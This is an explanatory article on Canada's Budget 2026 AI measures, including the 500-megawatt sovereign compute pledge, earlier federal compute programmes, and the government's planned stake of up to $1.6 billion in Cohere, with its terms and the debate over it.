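# Canada's Budget 2026: sovereign AI computing, the stake in Cohere, AI adoption and digital safety

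## The budget and the federal AI programmes it builds on, 2024 to mid-2026

On 5 November 2026 François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's minister of finance and national revenue, tabled the federal budget in the House of Commons. Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026), titled "Masters of our destiny", sets out the government's plans for spending, taxes and borrowing over the next several years. The department's *Cover letter by Prime Minister and Finance Minister* (2026), from Champagne and Prime Minister Mark Carney, begins with sovereignty and gives the French version of the title, *maîtres chez nous*. Quebec's Liberals won the 1962 provincial election on that slogan and a promise to nationalise private electricity companies, so many Canadians associate it with control over infrastructure in particular.

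BNN Bloomberg's *CanCon, espionage and Trudeau's archives* (2026) reported that the government proposed $142.1 billion in new spending and projected a steady decline in the deficit. Smith (2026), in *The Liberals are spending Canada's energy windfall in a bid to boost*, put the projected deficit at $62.3 billion. That figure comes after the government had booked an extra $21.5 billion in revenue and savings since the spring, mostly because of higher oil prices. The largest commitments have little to do with AI. Gillmore (2026), in *'Betting the farm'*, reported $400 billion in capital investment over six years and $22 billion in measures to make life more affordable.

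The AI measures fit in a short list:

- a promise to "enable Canadian AI companies to access 500 [megawatts] of sovereign AI compute", using backstops (government promises to cover a payment if the buyer or borrower fails to pay) and offtake agreements (contracts to buy a facility's output before anyone has built it);
- a $1 billion Government Transformation Fund for federal IT projects, under Digital Transformation Canada, the new organisation that is to lead AI adoption across the public service;
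- $21.8 million for a fellowship programme that will recruit experts to work with that organisation;
- money for AI governance and for a new regulator, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which is to enforce new privacy and online-harms laws.

*Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026) is the source for the wording of the computing promise, and *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* (Osborne, 2026) is the source for the two Digital Transformation Canada figures. On 29 October, a week before the budget, the government committed up to $1.6 billion for a stake in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI models.

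Coverage of the budget varied in how much emphasis it gave AI. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada's technology* (2026) made the 500 megawatts the main story. Kervin (2026), in *What tech leaders need to know from Budget 2026*, led with federal IT spending and changes to the tax credit for research and development. McIntyre (2026), in *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget*, focused on the Canada Growth Incentive, a tax break for entrepreneurs and investors. Scott wrote that this tax break had drawn much of the attention after budget day.

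The spending figures support the second view. The transformation fund and the fellowship together make up about 0.7 percent of the new spending, and the fund is for IT projects in general. The computing promise is harder to express as a share of spending, because a guarantee can cost little or a great deal depending on whether the borrower repays.

### How a Canadian budget takes effect

Tabling a budget does not change any law or release any money. The finance minister moves that the House of Commons approve the government's budgetary policy in general. MPs debate the motion for up to four sitting days and then vote. By convention this is a confidence vote, so a government that loses must resign or ask for an election.

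A government that wins still has to put the plan into law and secure the money for it. Tax changes, new legal powers and new public bodies go into one or more budget implementation bills, which the Commons and the Senate have to pass. Most programme spending goes through the estimates, the lists of sums that departments ask Parliament to grant. MPs vote on these several times a year. Some spending falls outside that yearly cycle because a statute authorises it directly.

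MPs passed Budget 2026 on 19 November (BNN Bloomberg, *Liberals' 2026 budget passes in House of Commons*, 2026) by 162 votes to 151 (Murray, *House of Commons approves federal budget in 162 to 151 vote*, 2026). Budget 2025 had passed by only 170 to 168, when the Liberals held a minority of seats. Elizabeth May, then leader of the Greens, supplied the crucial vote, while two New Democrats and two Conservatives abstained or stayed away (Lord, *Liberals expected to face House of Commons vote on Budget 2026 today*, 2026).

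The vote of 19 November kept the government in office and showed that the Commons supports its general plan. The AI measures still need any legislation and spending authority each requires. The transformation fund mainly needs Parliament to approve its spending through the estimates. A regulator needs a statute that creates it and gives it powers, and a loan guarantee needs a public body with the legal authority to sign it.

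### Compute, and why governments count it in megawatts

In AI, "compute" means the specialised chips used to train and run models, and the data centres that house them. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Answering a single request takes far fewer, but a company with many customers needs capacity around the clock to handle their requests.

Developers describe a data centre by the electrical power it can draw, because chip counts and calculations per second go out of date quickly. Each generation of chips does more work than the last, and owners replace chips every few years. The building, the cooling plant and above all the connection to the electricity grid last much longer, and in many places the grid connection takes the longest to get. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts.

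A rack of the AI system that Nvidia, the leading chip designer, began selling widely in 2025 holds 72 chips and draws roughly 130 kilowatts. One megawatt can therefore power between seven and eight racks, or about 550 chips, and 500 megawatts could power around 275,000 if all of the electricity went to the racks. Some is always used for cooling or lost in the electrical equipment, which might add a fifth to the power needed. A site drawing 500 megawatts in total would then support nearer 230,000 chips. Builders sometimes quote the power that reaches the computers and sometimes the power of the whole site, so two "500-megawatt" projects can differ by tens of thousands of chips. The budget does not specify which measure the government means.

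Another weakness of megawatts as a policy target is that they measure a site's electrical capacity, not its computing power. A site full of new chips can deliver several times as much computing as one with the same rating full of old chips. The rating also does not show who can use the machines, at what price, or under which country's law. The question of law matters a good deal here because the budget does not define "sovereign".

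Canada starts from a low base. Scott cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that the country now has 300 megawatts of AI data-centre capacity available. Bell, the telecoms company, plans four times as much, 1,200 megawatts, at a single site in Saskatchewan. The site is part of a build-out that BetaKit, the technology news outlet Scott writes for, has priced at $50 billion. If that sum covers little beyond the site and its chips, a megawatt costs a little over $40 million. This ratio is crude and comes from one unbuilt project, but it helps in judging the federal programmes. At that price, $1 billion buys about 24 megawatts, and 500 megawatts cost about $21 billion.

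### The shortage that firms and researchers described in 2024

In the summer of 2024 the federal government consulted Canadian firms and researchers about their need for compute, and they said they did not have enough. University researchers mostly depend on shared national computing clusters, where they compete for allocations and wait in queues. Companies can rent from a cloud provider, but AI chips are expensive to rent, and a young company has to pay for them long before its product earns money. The largest providers are American, so a firm that rents may come to depend on a foreign supplier.

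Two years later, startups say they struggle to find computing capacity, a problem that more money would only partly solve. Ali Asaria of Transformer Lab told BetaKit that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price." According to Scott, smaller companies do worst because data-centre builders need very large purchase commitments before lenders will finance a project, and demand is so high that builders can choose their customers. Builders therefore have good reason to prefer a foreign company with a strong balance sheet and credit rating to a domestic startup short of cash.

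The word "shortage" covers at least two problems. A subsidy directly helps a firm that can find chips but cannot afford them. But if builders have already promised their capacity to other customers, a subsidy may only raise the price, and the government has to get more capacity built or secure access for Canadian buyers. Federal programmes since 2024 have shifted between addressing these two problems.

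### The $2 billion strategy of Budget 2024

The government of Justin Trudeau, Carney's predecessor, created the first programme. Its Budget 2024, tabled on 16 April 2024, committed $2 billion over five years to what became the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy. The OECD's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026) lists three elements: mobilising private investment, building public supercomputing infrastructure, and an AI Compute Access Fund. The government published the details in December 2024, after the consultation, and divided the money as follows.

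Up to $700 million was for the AI Compute Challenge, which used federal contributions to encourage private investment in new or expanded AI data centres in Canada. The Canadian developer Cohere received the first large award, of up to $240 million, in December 2024, to pay for computing capacity in a new Canadian data centre operated by CoreWeave, an American company. The award showed early on that "sovereign" could mean that the machines were in Canada, even if Canadians did not own them.

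Up to $1 billion was for public infrastructure. The largest share, up to $705 million, was for a new supercomputer that Canadian researchers and firms would share. Up to $200 million more was for improving existing public systems, and the funding would also cover a smaller secure facility for government and industry research. Public systems address the researchers' complaint better than the startups' because they allocate computing time by application. That suits a project with a beginning and an end better than a commercial service that must always be ready to respond to customers.

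The remaining $300 million was for the AI Compute Access Fund, which pays part of what Canadian companies spend on AI computing. The fund opened to applicants in mid-2025. It is the most direct response to the complaint about price, and it was the quickest to set up because it uses existing data centres. Nichols (2026) reported in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access* that by late November 2026 the fund had grown to $1 billion and offered more generous terms for computing bought from a sovereign provider.

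Sean Mullin, a former lead economic adviser to the prime minister who helped design and launch the $2 billion strategy, is among those who now see promise in the 500-megawatt plan. The cost of computing capacity may explain why he would want a second programme of a different kind. At the price implied by the Bell project, the whole $2 billion would pay for just under 50 megawatts. That much public money can build a research computer and help a few hundred companies with their computing bills, but private lenders and investors have to fund any large increase in Canada's capacity.

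### The $15 billion scheme that never launched

In its fall economic statement of December 2024, days after publishing the details of the compute strategy, Trudeau's government had already offered up to $15 billion in loans and equity for AI data centres. It wanted Canadian pension funds, which manage very large sums and invest much of them abroad, to invest alongside it. The offer was more than seven times the size of the compute strategy, but unlike grants, loans are repaid with interest if the project succeeds, and equity stakes may gain value.

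The scheme, hindered from the start by political upheaval, never launched. The finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, resigned on the day of the statement, and Trudeau announced his own departure three weeks later. Carney became prime minister in March 2025. He then created the post of minister of artificial intelligence and gave it to Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster.

Solomon described a narrower role for Ottawa in remarks that The Logic reported in its coverage of Budget 2025. He said the government had to keep the sensitive data it collects under Canadian law and make sure no foreign power could force a cloud provider to hand it over. This would require some data centres, he said, and the government would take part in them, "but we are not here to necessarily support a huge industry."

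Even the narrow aim is difficult. The Logic also reported that the federal innovation department estimated it would need up to three years to move its own computing off Amazon Web Services, the American cloud provider, and that the only likely alternatives were similar companies. This dependence reflects poorly on the government's pursuit of sovereignty, but it also supports the government's concern. No Canadian provider yet has the necessary size and range of services, and Canadian providers will have trouble growing while the federal government, their most obvious customer, buys elsewhere.

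Canadian data-centre developers made much the same argument before Budget 2025. They asked governments to commit to buying capacity from Canadian-owned providers and to offer tax incentives to companies that did so. The request makes sense because a developer can borrow against signed purchase contracts, whereas one with some federal equity but no customers would still have to persuade a bank to lend against an empty building. The $15 billion scheme offered capital and only indirectly addressed the lack of customers, which these developers had put first. The offtake agreements in Budget 2026 are much closer to what they requested.

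### Budget 2025

Carney's first budget, which Champagne tabled on 4 November 2025, returned to public infrastructure with $925.6 million over five years for "sovereign public AI infrastructure" (Lewis, 2025, *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'*). The government said the money was meant to give Canada the capacity to compete globally within a secure environment.

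The government took $800 million of the $925.6 million from funds it had already set aside in its fiscal plan. Only $125.6 million, or about 14 percent, was new. Adding the $925.6 million to the previous year's $2 billion would probably count much of the same money twice.

The other AI measures in Budget 2025 cost less and prepared for larger ones. The government said it would let the Canada Infrastructure Bank, a federal corporation that lends to infrastructure projects, invest in AI infrastructure. It made the AI minister responsible for finding promising private data-centre projects and signing memoranda of understanding with their developers. Statistics Canada received $25 million over six years to measure how Canadians and Canadian businesses use AI. These measures did not create a new fund for private data centres on the scale of the abandoned $15 billion.

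All of this was part of a wider economic plan. *Chapter 1* of the spring 2026 fiscal update (Department of Finance Canada, 2026) describes the aim of Budget 2025 as moving the economy away from reliance on a single trade partner. That partner is the United States, which also supplies most of the cloud computing that Canadian companies and departments use.

### Data-centre proposals and the public supercomputer, January to April 2026

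The government used the new approach to private projects within a few months. From mid-January to mid-February 2026, it invited developers to propose sovereign AI data centres of more than 100 megawatts. One site of that size would add at least a third to the 300 megawatts Canada has now. The government then reached an agreement with TELUS, a telecommunications company based in Vancouver. TELUS already operated an AI data centre in Rimouski, Quebec, which it advertised as sovereign.

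This method differs from everything in the 2024 strategy. The developer brings the site, the power and the investors, and the government offers political backing and perhaps help with obstacles under federal control. This costs the treasury very little, but the government has less influence over who uses the capacity than it does under a grant programme, where it chooses and pays the recipient. A developer that has raised its own money will want to sell to the customers who pay most reliably, and Canadian startups are already losing out to those customers.

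On 15 April 2026 the government opened applications for the Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program, which has about $890 million to build a public AI supercomputer for researchers, innovators and institutions. *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (Government of Canada, 2026) describes the planned system as one of the most advanced AI supercomputing systems. The money comes from Budgets 2024 and 2025, and the total is about $185 million more than the $705 million the government reserved for the supercomputer in 2024.

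The call for applications came one day short of two years after Budget 2024. Before anyone can use the computer, the government still has to choose an applicant, negotiate an agreement and order chips, and the applicant has to build it. AI chips improve a great deal in the time this takes, so a delay helps somewhat if it means that the operator buys a newer generation. But researchers who said in 2024 that they lacked compute have had to do without this machine in the meantime. The two years are also the best available guide to how soon anyone might use the capacity promised in November 2026.

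### AI for All

These programmes had no overall strategy until the middle of 2026. The government revealed the pillars of one in its spring economic update, which BetaKit covered in *AI strategy pillars, new SMB procurement program revealed in Canada's Spring Economic*. The update's main announcement was the Canada Strong Fund, a sovereign wealth fund with an initial federal contribution of $25 billion. Patrick Searle of the Council of Canadian Innovators, which represents Canadian technology companies, said the forthcoming strategies might remove barriers to growth but that the update itself "came up short".

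The full strategy, AI for All, appeared on 4 June 2026. It organises federal AI policy under six pillars and includes AI adoption targets. According to the foreword in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, more than 3,500 Canadian companies develop AI solutions, and over 150,000 people work for them. Most of the foreword's examples show AI in use. One technology could shorten the wait to see a medical specialist by many months. The Canadian company Croptimistic maps soil so that farmers can use less fertiliser and harvest more. Other firms help manufacturers and mines stay competitive through trade disputes.

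These examples imply a different use for public money than the compute programmes had served since 2024. A company that maps soil needs some computing, but it needs customers and data at least as much, and it has no obvious need for a share in a data centre of several hundred megawatts. The case for large sovereign capacity rests mainly on companies that train big models, of which Canada has very few, and on the expectation that everyone else's use of AI will grow enough to use the capacity. In the foreword, the government promises AI that is "responsible, safe, and sovereign" without ranking the three. Budget 2026 includes measures for each, along with money for AI adoption within the government.

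### Old money and new money

The table separates what the government had announced before 5 November 2026 from what the budget added.

| Measure | First announced | Amount | New in Budget 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | April 2024 | $2 billion over five years | No |
| Loans and equity for AI data centres | December 2024 | Up to $15 billion | No; never launched |
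| Sovereign public AI infrastructure | November 2025 | $925.6 million, including $800 million already set aside | No |
| Call for large data-centre proposals | January 2026 | No dedicated fund in Budget 2025 | No |
| Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program | Call opened April 2026 | About $890 million, from Budgets 2024 and 2025 | No |
| Stake in Cohere | 29 October 2026 | Up to $1.6 billion | No; announced a week earlier |
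| Access to 500 megawatts of sovereign compute | 5 November 2026 | A capacity target, to be met through guarantees and purchase agreements | Yes |
| Government Transformation Fund | 5 November 2026 | $1 billion | Yes |
| Digital Transformation Canada fellowship | 5 November 2026 | $21.8 million | Yes |

The amounts in the table overlap, so adding them together overstates the total. The compute strategy, the infrastructure money of Budget 2025 and the supercomputer programme add up to about $3.8 billion, but the supercomputer's $890 million is already included in the other two. Without that double counting, the total is $2.9 billion. If the $800 million that the government reused in 2025 came out of the 2024 strategy, the total is about $2.1 billion. These sums leave out the later growth of the AI Compute Access Fund. At roughly the Bell project's price per megawatt, even $3.8 billion would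 pay for less than a fifth of the 500 megawatts that the government now wants Canadian companies to have.

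## 29 October 2026: the federal stake in Cohere

On 29 October 2026, a week before the budget, Carney announced at Mila, the Montreal AI research institute, that Ottawa would buy up to $1.6 billion of shares in Cohere. This was the government's largest AI commitment of the autumn among those with a dollar figure. Nearly all federal AI money since 2024 had gone to building computing capacity or helping companies pay for it. The purchase would give the government part ownership of a company that trains models, and the value of its stake would rise or fall with the company's.

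### What Cohere makes

Cohere started in September 2019, according to The Logic. Its founders are Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang. Gomez, the chief executive, was an intern at Google when he and seven others wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models.

The company sells to businesses and governments, and few members of the public use its models directly. Its Command models write and summarise text. Embed converts documents into lists of numbers so software can find passages with similar meanings, and Rerank sorts the search results by relevance. Cohere described this range in August 2025, soon after launching North, a platform that combines the models and lets AI agents carry out office tasks. If a bank employee asks North about a lending rule, the search models find the relevant passages in the bank's files and a Command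 model writes an answer from them.

Customers can run all of this on their own hardware. North needs as few as two AI chips, according to PYMNTS's *Startup Cohere Raises $500 Million for Its AI Model for Enterprises*, so a bank or a shipbuilder can use it without sending its records to an outside cloud. Cohere calls this "sovereign AI", meaning the customer keeps control of the data.

Cohere's models are less capable than the best ones available, which come from a few American companies. Chinese developers make the best models that anyone can download. A model that fits on two chips is generally weaker on hard problems than one that runs across many. The government also implied a gap when it promised, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), that the money would let Cohere develop "far more advanced models". The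 gap probably matters little to a customer who wants to search contracts or summarise meetings. It matters more for long software projects or scientific research, and customers may come to expect that level of ability from every supplier.

### Revenue and price

By August 2025 Cohere's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the contracts in force, had reached US$100 million, and the company was aiming for US$200 million by the end of the year. Dina (2026) reported in *‘Frontier fatalism’* that this revenue grew by more than 165 percent in the year to the end of September 2026. If it was between US$100 million and US$200 million at the start of that period, it was at least US$265 million to US$530 million at the end.

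Over the same period the number of customers rose twentyfold to 300, including Bell, Fujitsu, RBC, TD Bank and PwC. That implies about 15 a year earlier, so either Cohere then depended on a few very large contracts or it has changed whom it counts as a customer. If both growth rates are right, average revenue per customer has fallen by more than 85 percent, so most of the new customers must be small or just starting out.

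Cohere's valuation rose faster than its revenue. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025) reported that investors valued the company at US$5.5 billion in 2024 and about US$7 billion in September 2025. In October 2026 they valued it at US$20.5 billion before the new investment, or roughly 40 to 77 times its yearly revenue. A buyer at that price needs revenue to keep multiplying for years. Because the price nearly tripled in a year, a large gain will be harder for the federal government to make than for investors who bought in 2025.

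### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Part of that rise came with a plan to expand in Europe. On 24 April 2026, Cohere announced plans to merge with Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg AI company that also sells to governments and regulated industries. SiliconANGLE's *AI startups Cohere, Aleph Alpha to merge with $600M in new funding* (2026) reported that Schwarz Group, Germany's largest retailer and already a major investor in Aleph Alpha, would lead a funding round in the combined company with a "structured financing commitment" of US$600 million. Such a commitment can include loans that convert into shares, or money that the investor releases in stages, so Schwarz may not be investing on the same terms as the other investors.

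The merger needed approval from Aleph Alpha's shareholders and the authorities (Chowdhry, *Cohere And Aleph Alpha*), and the companies planned to anchor the combined business in both Germany and Canada. Reports differ on whether the merger is complete. On the day of the federal announcement, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (McLauchlan, 2026) described Cohere as in the final steps of acquiring Aleph Alpha. Four days later, *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026) described the two as recently merged. Cohere also bought Aisle, a Czech startup that applies AI to cybersecurity, in October.

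The merger helps explain why Ottawa wanted a promise about the headquarters. A Toronto company with a few hundred Canadian employees has little reason to move, but with a second base in Germany and a German lead investor, Cohere could shift its senior staff and research there over several years without announcing a departure.

### From grants to shares

About a year before the deal, the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, said, "We will build Cohere, and we will make it a Canadian champion." Scott (2026), in *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, treats her remark as the start of a dramatic shift in policy under Carney. Ottawa had already agreed to contribute up to $240 million towards Cohere's computing in the data centre that CoreWeave was to operate, but that contribution gave the government no share of Cohere. *Strategic Response Fund*, a statement by the federal innovation department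 (ISED), puts the cost of the project in Cambridge, Ontario, at $725 million, so the federal contribution covers about a third.

Some public money was already invested in Cohere's shares. The Business Development Bank of Canada, a federal lender and investor, joined the September 2025 financing. The Public Sector Pension Investment Board, which invests the pensions of federal employees, had bought in earlier. Both make their own investment decisions, whereas the prime minister announced the October 2026 purchase, which was far larger.

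In June 2026, the government set out a general policy of buying shares in companies as part of its AI for All strategy. It created the $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund. The Logic (2026), which obtained a version of the strategy before its release, reported that the fund was to "close the scaleup capital gap" for promising AI companies and help keep them in Canada. A scaleup is a company that has found customers and needs a great deal of money to grow. Canadian firms often sell themselves to foreign buyers at this stage. The strategy also raised the possibility of using the $25 billion sovereign wealth fund to back "emerging national champions".

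The Logic noted that Ottawa had until then mostly given technology companies grants or something close to loans. A young company that spends everything it earns on growth can rarely make loan payments, so selling shares suits it better because it owes nothing on a fixed date. The government takes on more risk as a shareholder, since lenders are repaid first when a company fails.

The Cohere purchase is more than three times the size of the Tech Growth Fund, which Solomon has said will invest in small and medium-sized companies. Scott thinks it is probably the largest federal equity investment ever made in a single private technology company, and nearly as large as the sum the government recently promised to all of Canadian venture capital. In September the *Globe and Mail* reported talks about a financing of US$2 billion to US$3 billion from the government and existing backers together, but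 by the end of October Cohere was seeking up to US$5 billion.

### The terms the government has made public

Cohere is seeking up to $7 billion in its Series E financing round, at a valuation of $35.7 billion. Cohere (2026) calls it the largest private capital raise in Canadian history. Schwarz is leading the round. Bell Ventures and Bullhound Capital are new investors alongside the Canadian government, while Nvidia, Inovia Capital and Prosperity7 Ventures had invested before.

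The Canada Development Investment Corporation, a federal corporation that manages commercial assets Ottawa owns, negotiated for the government. It owns the company that runs the Trans Mountain oil pipeline, and one of its subsidiaries held the government's shares in General Motors after the 2009 rescue. Carney said Ottawa was investing in Cohere on a "commercial basis", which implies that it expects a return and pays about what private investors pay.

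The government could invest up to US$1.14 billion, about 23 percent of the full round. That maximum is nearly twice the US$600 million contribution from Schwarz, the lead investor, if Schwarz has not added to it. Ottawa may therefore be the largest single source of new money, even though it presents itself as joining private investors.

In return Cohere has agreed to:

- create at least 1,000 well-paid technical jobs in Canada by 2030;
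- commit $1.7 billion or more to additional computing infrastructure in Canada, also by 2030;
- remain a Canadian corporation with its headquarters in Canada;
- fund research partnerships and open up opportunities for students and recent graduates;
- continue its work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

The promises on jobs and computing are the easiest to check because each has a number and a date. At the Bell project's price per megawatt, $1.7 billion would pay for about 40 megawatts, or roughly a twelfth of the 500 megawatts that the government promised Canadian AI companies a week later. The word "additional" leaves unclear where the count starts and whether Cohere may include spending at Cambridge. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reports a larger plan, for $4 billion of research and infrastructure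 by the end of 2031. The two figures can't be compared directly because the larger one includes research and runs a year longer.

The safety promise is the vaguest. Cohere already works with the institute and could keep the promise by continuing to do so. A stronger version would have required the company, for example, to give the institute its new models for testing before release or to publish the results.

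The government will pay in stages and has promised regular reports on Cohere's progress. Staged payment is common in venture capital, where an investor often pays the next instalment only once the company reaches a target. The announcement ties the stages to accountability in general terms, but Scott found that venture capitalists still wanted to know what milestones Cohere had to hit.

### Whether Canadians own any of it yet

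Sources differ on whether Canada already owned part of Cohere on 29 October. According to Trinh's headline, Canadian taxpayers own part of the company "now", and Carney said that day that Canada "has a stake in it". But the government's announcement describes a "commitment" and a "planned" investment. The Canadian Press' *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere* (2026) reported that the government "will invest", and on 2 November McIntyre still described the investment as planned.

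The confusion arises partly because a large funding round can have several closes. On 29 October Cohere completed a first close, when an initial group of investors signs and the company usually issues them shares. Others can join at later closes. Cohere's chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of" the target, though the company declined to give an amount. Dina lists the government among the new investors, so the government may already hold some shares, but almost certainly not $1.6 billion worth, because it is paying in stages.

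Earlier federal funding for Cohere suggests that such arrangements take time. The government announced the $240 million for computing in December 2024 and completed the agreement in March 2025. It is unclear whether the government has paid anything for the shares. The date of the last instalment is also unclear.

It is also unclear where the purchase appears in Budget 2026, but federal accounting rules explain why it might be hard to see there. A grant adds to the deficit. When Ottawa buys shares at a fair price, it exchanges cash for an asset of equal value, which increases its borrowing but not the deficit. The deficit grows only if the shares lose value and the government writes them down. The projected deficit of $62.3 billion could therefore exclude the full $1.6 billion even if the government paid all of it this year. The word "commercial" also matters, because if the government knowingly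 overpaid, it would have to record the excess as spending.

### How large the stake would be

The size of the federal share depends on whether the $35.7 billion valuation includes the money raised in the round. A company's pre-money valuation is its value before a financing. Adding the cash raised gives the post-money valuation, and an investor's share is the amount invested divided by that total.

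Bloomberg's figures strongly suggest that Cohere's $35.7 billion valuation includes the new money. Bloomberg reported a pre-money valuation of US$20.5 billion and a full round of US$5 billion, for a total of US$25.5 billion. It also put the federal maximum at US$1.14 billion, which implies an exchange rate of about 1.40 Canadian dollars to the American dollar. At that rate, the total is $35.8 billion, almost exactly Cohere's number, and the company was worth about $28.7 billion without the new money.

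| Case | Value after the round | Federal payment | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation includes new money; round raises $7 billion | $35.7 billion | $1.6 billion | 4.5% |
| Valuation includes new money; round raises only $5 billion | $33.7 billion | $1.6 billion | 4.7% |
| Valuation includes new money; government pays half its maximum | $35.7 billion | $0.8 billion | 2.2% |
| Valuation excludes new money; round raises $7 billion | $42.7 billion | $1.6 billion | 3.7% |

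The best estimate of the government's stake is about 4.5 percent, if it pays in full and every instalment buys shares at the October price. If the contract fixes that price and Cohere does well, later instalments will buy shares for less than they are worth. If each instalment buys at the current price instead, the government will get fewer shares as the company grows. The stake will also shrink whenever Cohere issues new shares to employees or investors. A later funding round that sold a fifth of the company would cut it from 4.5 percent to 3.6 percent unless the government bought more.

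### What a shareholder of that size can do

A 4.5 percent stake gives the government very little voting power. Under the Canada Business Corporations Act, shareholders elect directors by simple majority. Merging the company, selling substantially all of its assets or moving its incorporation abroad requires two-thirds of the votes cast, so a single shareholder needs more than a third of the votes to be sure of blocking any of these steps. Holders of 5 percent can require the directors to call a meeting, but the government's stake is just short of that. Ontario's statute sets the same thresholds. Cohere has more than 60 investors, according to CB Insights figures cited by Trinh, so the government would need allies to win most votes.

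Contracts matter much more than votes for an investor of this size. Venture investors often negotiate a board seat, regular financial information, or a veto over certain decisions. They also tend to buy preferred shares, which repay them in a sale before the founders and employees receive anything. A government could ask for less usual rights, such as a veto on moving the headquarters or a right to make the company buy back the government's shares if it leaves Canada. A 4.5 percent stake could protect Canada's interest quite well with terms like these, but without them the government has only a financial investment and some promises. The Canada Development Investment Corporation declined to tell McIntyre what terms the government had agreed to.

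The Investment Canada Act lets the federal cabinet block a foreign takeover that would harm national security, whether or not the government owns shares in the company. That weakens the case for a stake as protection against a hostile foreign buyer. But the act covers foreign acquisitions of Canadian businesses, so it offers little help if a company remains legally Canadian while it hires, trains models and makes its decisions elsewhere. The commitments on jobs and computing address that danger more directly.

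### The government's case

Carney's argument is mainly about choice. If businesses and governments can buy advanced AI only from a few foreign companies, those companies and their home governments influence what Canadians can use and on what terms. A strong Canadian supplier gives customers an alternative. The argument holds only if Cohere's products are good enough that customers would switch to them. Cohere's revenue growth suggests that some customers already find them good enough for some purposes.

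The security argument depends on Cohere letting customers run its models on their own systems, which any customer can buy today without owning shares. A stake helps only if Cohere would otherwise have grown too slowly, sold itself or moved away, which is what worries Solomon. Soltys (2026), in *Why Canada invested in Cohere*, links the policy to the loss of Taalas and Tenstorrent, two AI chip companies with Toronto roots, and reports that the minister sees it as his job to give such companies reasons to stay.

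A 4.5 percent holding would be worth $3.2 billion if Cohere doubled in value and issued no new shares. The $1.6 billion profit would be a little under $40 for each person in Canada, and a complete failure would lose the same amount. The financial return alone is a weak reason for a government to invest, since the same money could buy a much more diversified technology holding. The government's case has to rest mainly on choice and security, and any profit would reduce the cost of pursuing them.

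The government intends to make more investments like this one. On 2 November, Champagne described the deal as a model and said he expected the state to be more involved in strategic industries, where "scale matters" (Riehl, 2026, *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment*). He pointed out that other countries support their own AI champions. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks Cohere competes in a free market, but it doesn't show that Canada can afford to enter this subsidy race.

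### The objections

Adam Chambers, a Conservative MP, welcomed Cohere's growth but argued that if the terms were good for investors, private capital and Canada's very large pension funds should have supplied the money. "So what's the gap the government was trying to fill in this case?" he asked. The question is fair, because if the round fills, investors other than the federal government will provide about US$3.9 billion, more than Cohere was reportedly seeking in September from all sources, including Ottawa.

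The government could answer that it was buying the commitments as well as the shares. A pension fund has no reason to insist on a Canadian headquarters or 1,000 Canadian jobs, and may prefer a company free to move wherever costs are lowest. That answer is good if Cohere would have done less in Canada without the deal. But a growing company based in Toronto would have hired many Canadian engineers and bought some Canadian computing anyway, and only what the deal added counts as a benefit of the investment. Nobody outside the negotiations can estimate that addition without knowing what Cohere had already planned.

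Secrecy therefore makes the other objections harder to resolve. Leslyn Lewis, the Conservative critic for AI, has asked how much of Cohere Canadians will own and what say they will have in its direction. Chambers is withholding judgment on the value for taxpayers until he sees more. Companies have fair reasons to keep financing contracts private, since rivals could learn from them and other investors may have asked for confidentiality. Those reasons apply to Cohere's forecasts and perhaps to the detailed price terms, but much less to whether the government has a board seat or what it can do if Cohere breaks a promise. The government has promised reports on the company's progress on its commitments, but they will leave these questions unanswered.

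Critics also doubt that officials should choose which companies to back. Arvind Gupta, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who advised the government on its AI strategy, told The Logic in June that public equity could work if Ottawa invested alongside experienced venture capital firms, as Israel had done. In the 1990s Israel's Yozma programme put most of its public money into private funds, whose managers chose the companies. Ottawa chose Cohere itself, though private investors also invested at a roughly similar valuation.

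Their presence is some evidence that the price is reasonable, though it would be stronger evidence if they had all invested only for the return. Schwarz had an investment in Aleph Alpha to protect, Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers buy, and Bell is a customer with data centres to fill. These companies can profit from Cohere's growth even if its shares perform poorly. Inovia, Bullhound and Prosperity7 are closer to the investors Gupta had in mind.

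The amount is a problem even for people who favour public investment in technology. Jim Balsillie, former co-chief executive of the company that made the BlackBerry, argued that the deal undermines the case for strategic government investment, according to Riehl. The policy puts $1.6 billion into Cohere and $500 million into a fund for many other companies, so its reputation now depends heavily on Cohere. If Cohere fails, a future government may find it politically impossible to invest in a better company.

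Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a group that campaigns for faster economic growth, warned that Ottawa was becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator" of the same companies. A department choosing software should want the best product at the lowest price, but the government as a shareholder gains when Cohere wins the contract. If investors kept valuing Cohere at 40 to 77 times its revenue, every extra dollar of yearly federal business would add roughly $1.80 to $3.50 to the paper value of a 4.5 percent stake. Officials are unlikely to do that calculation when they buy software, but ministers who have called Cohere a champion also have a political reason to want it to succeed.

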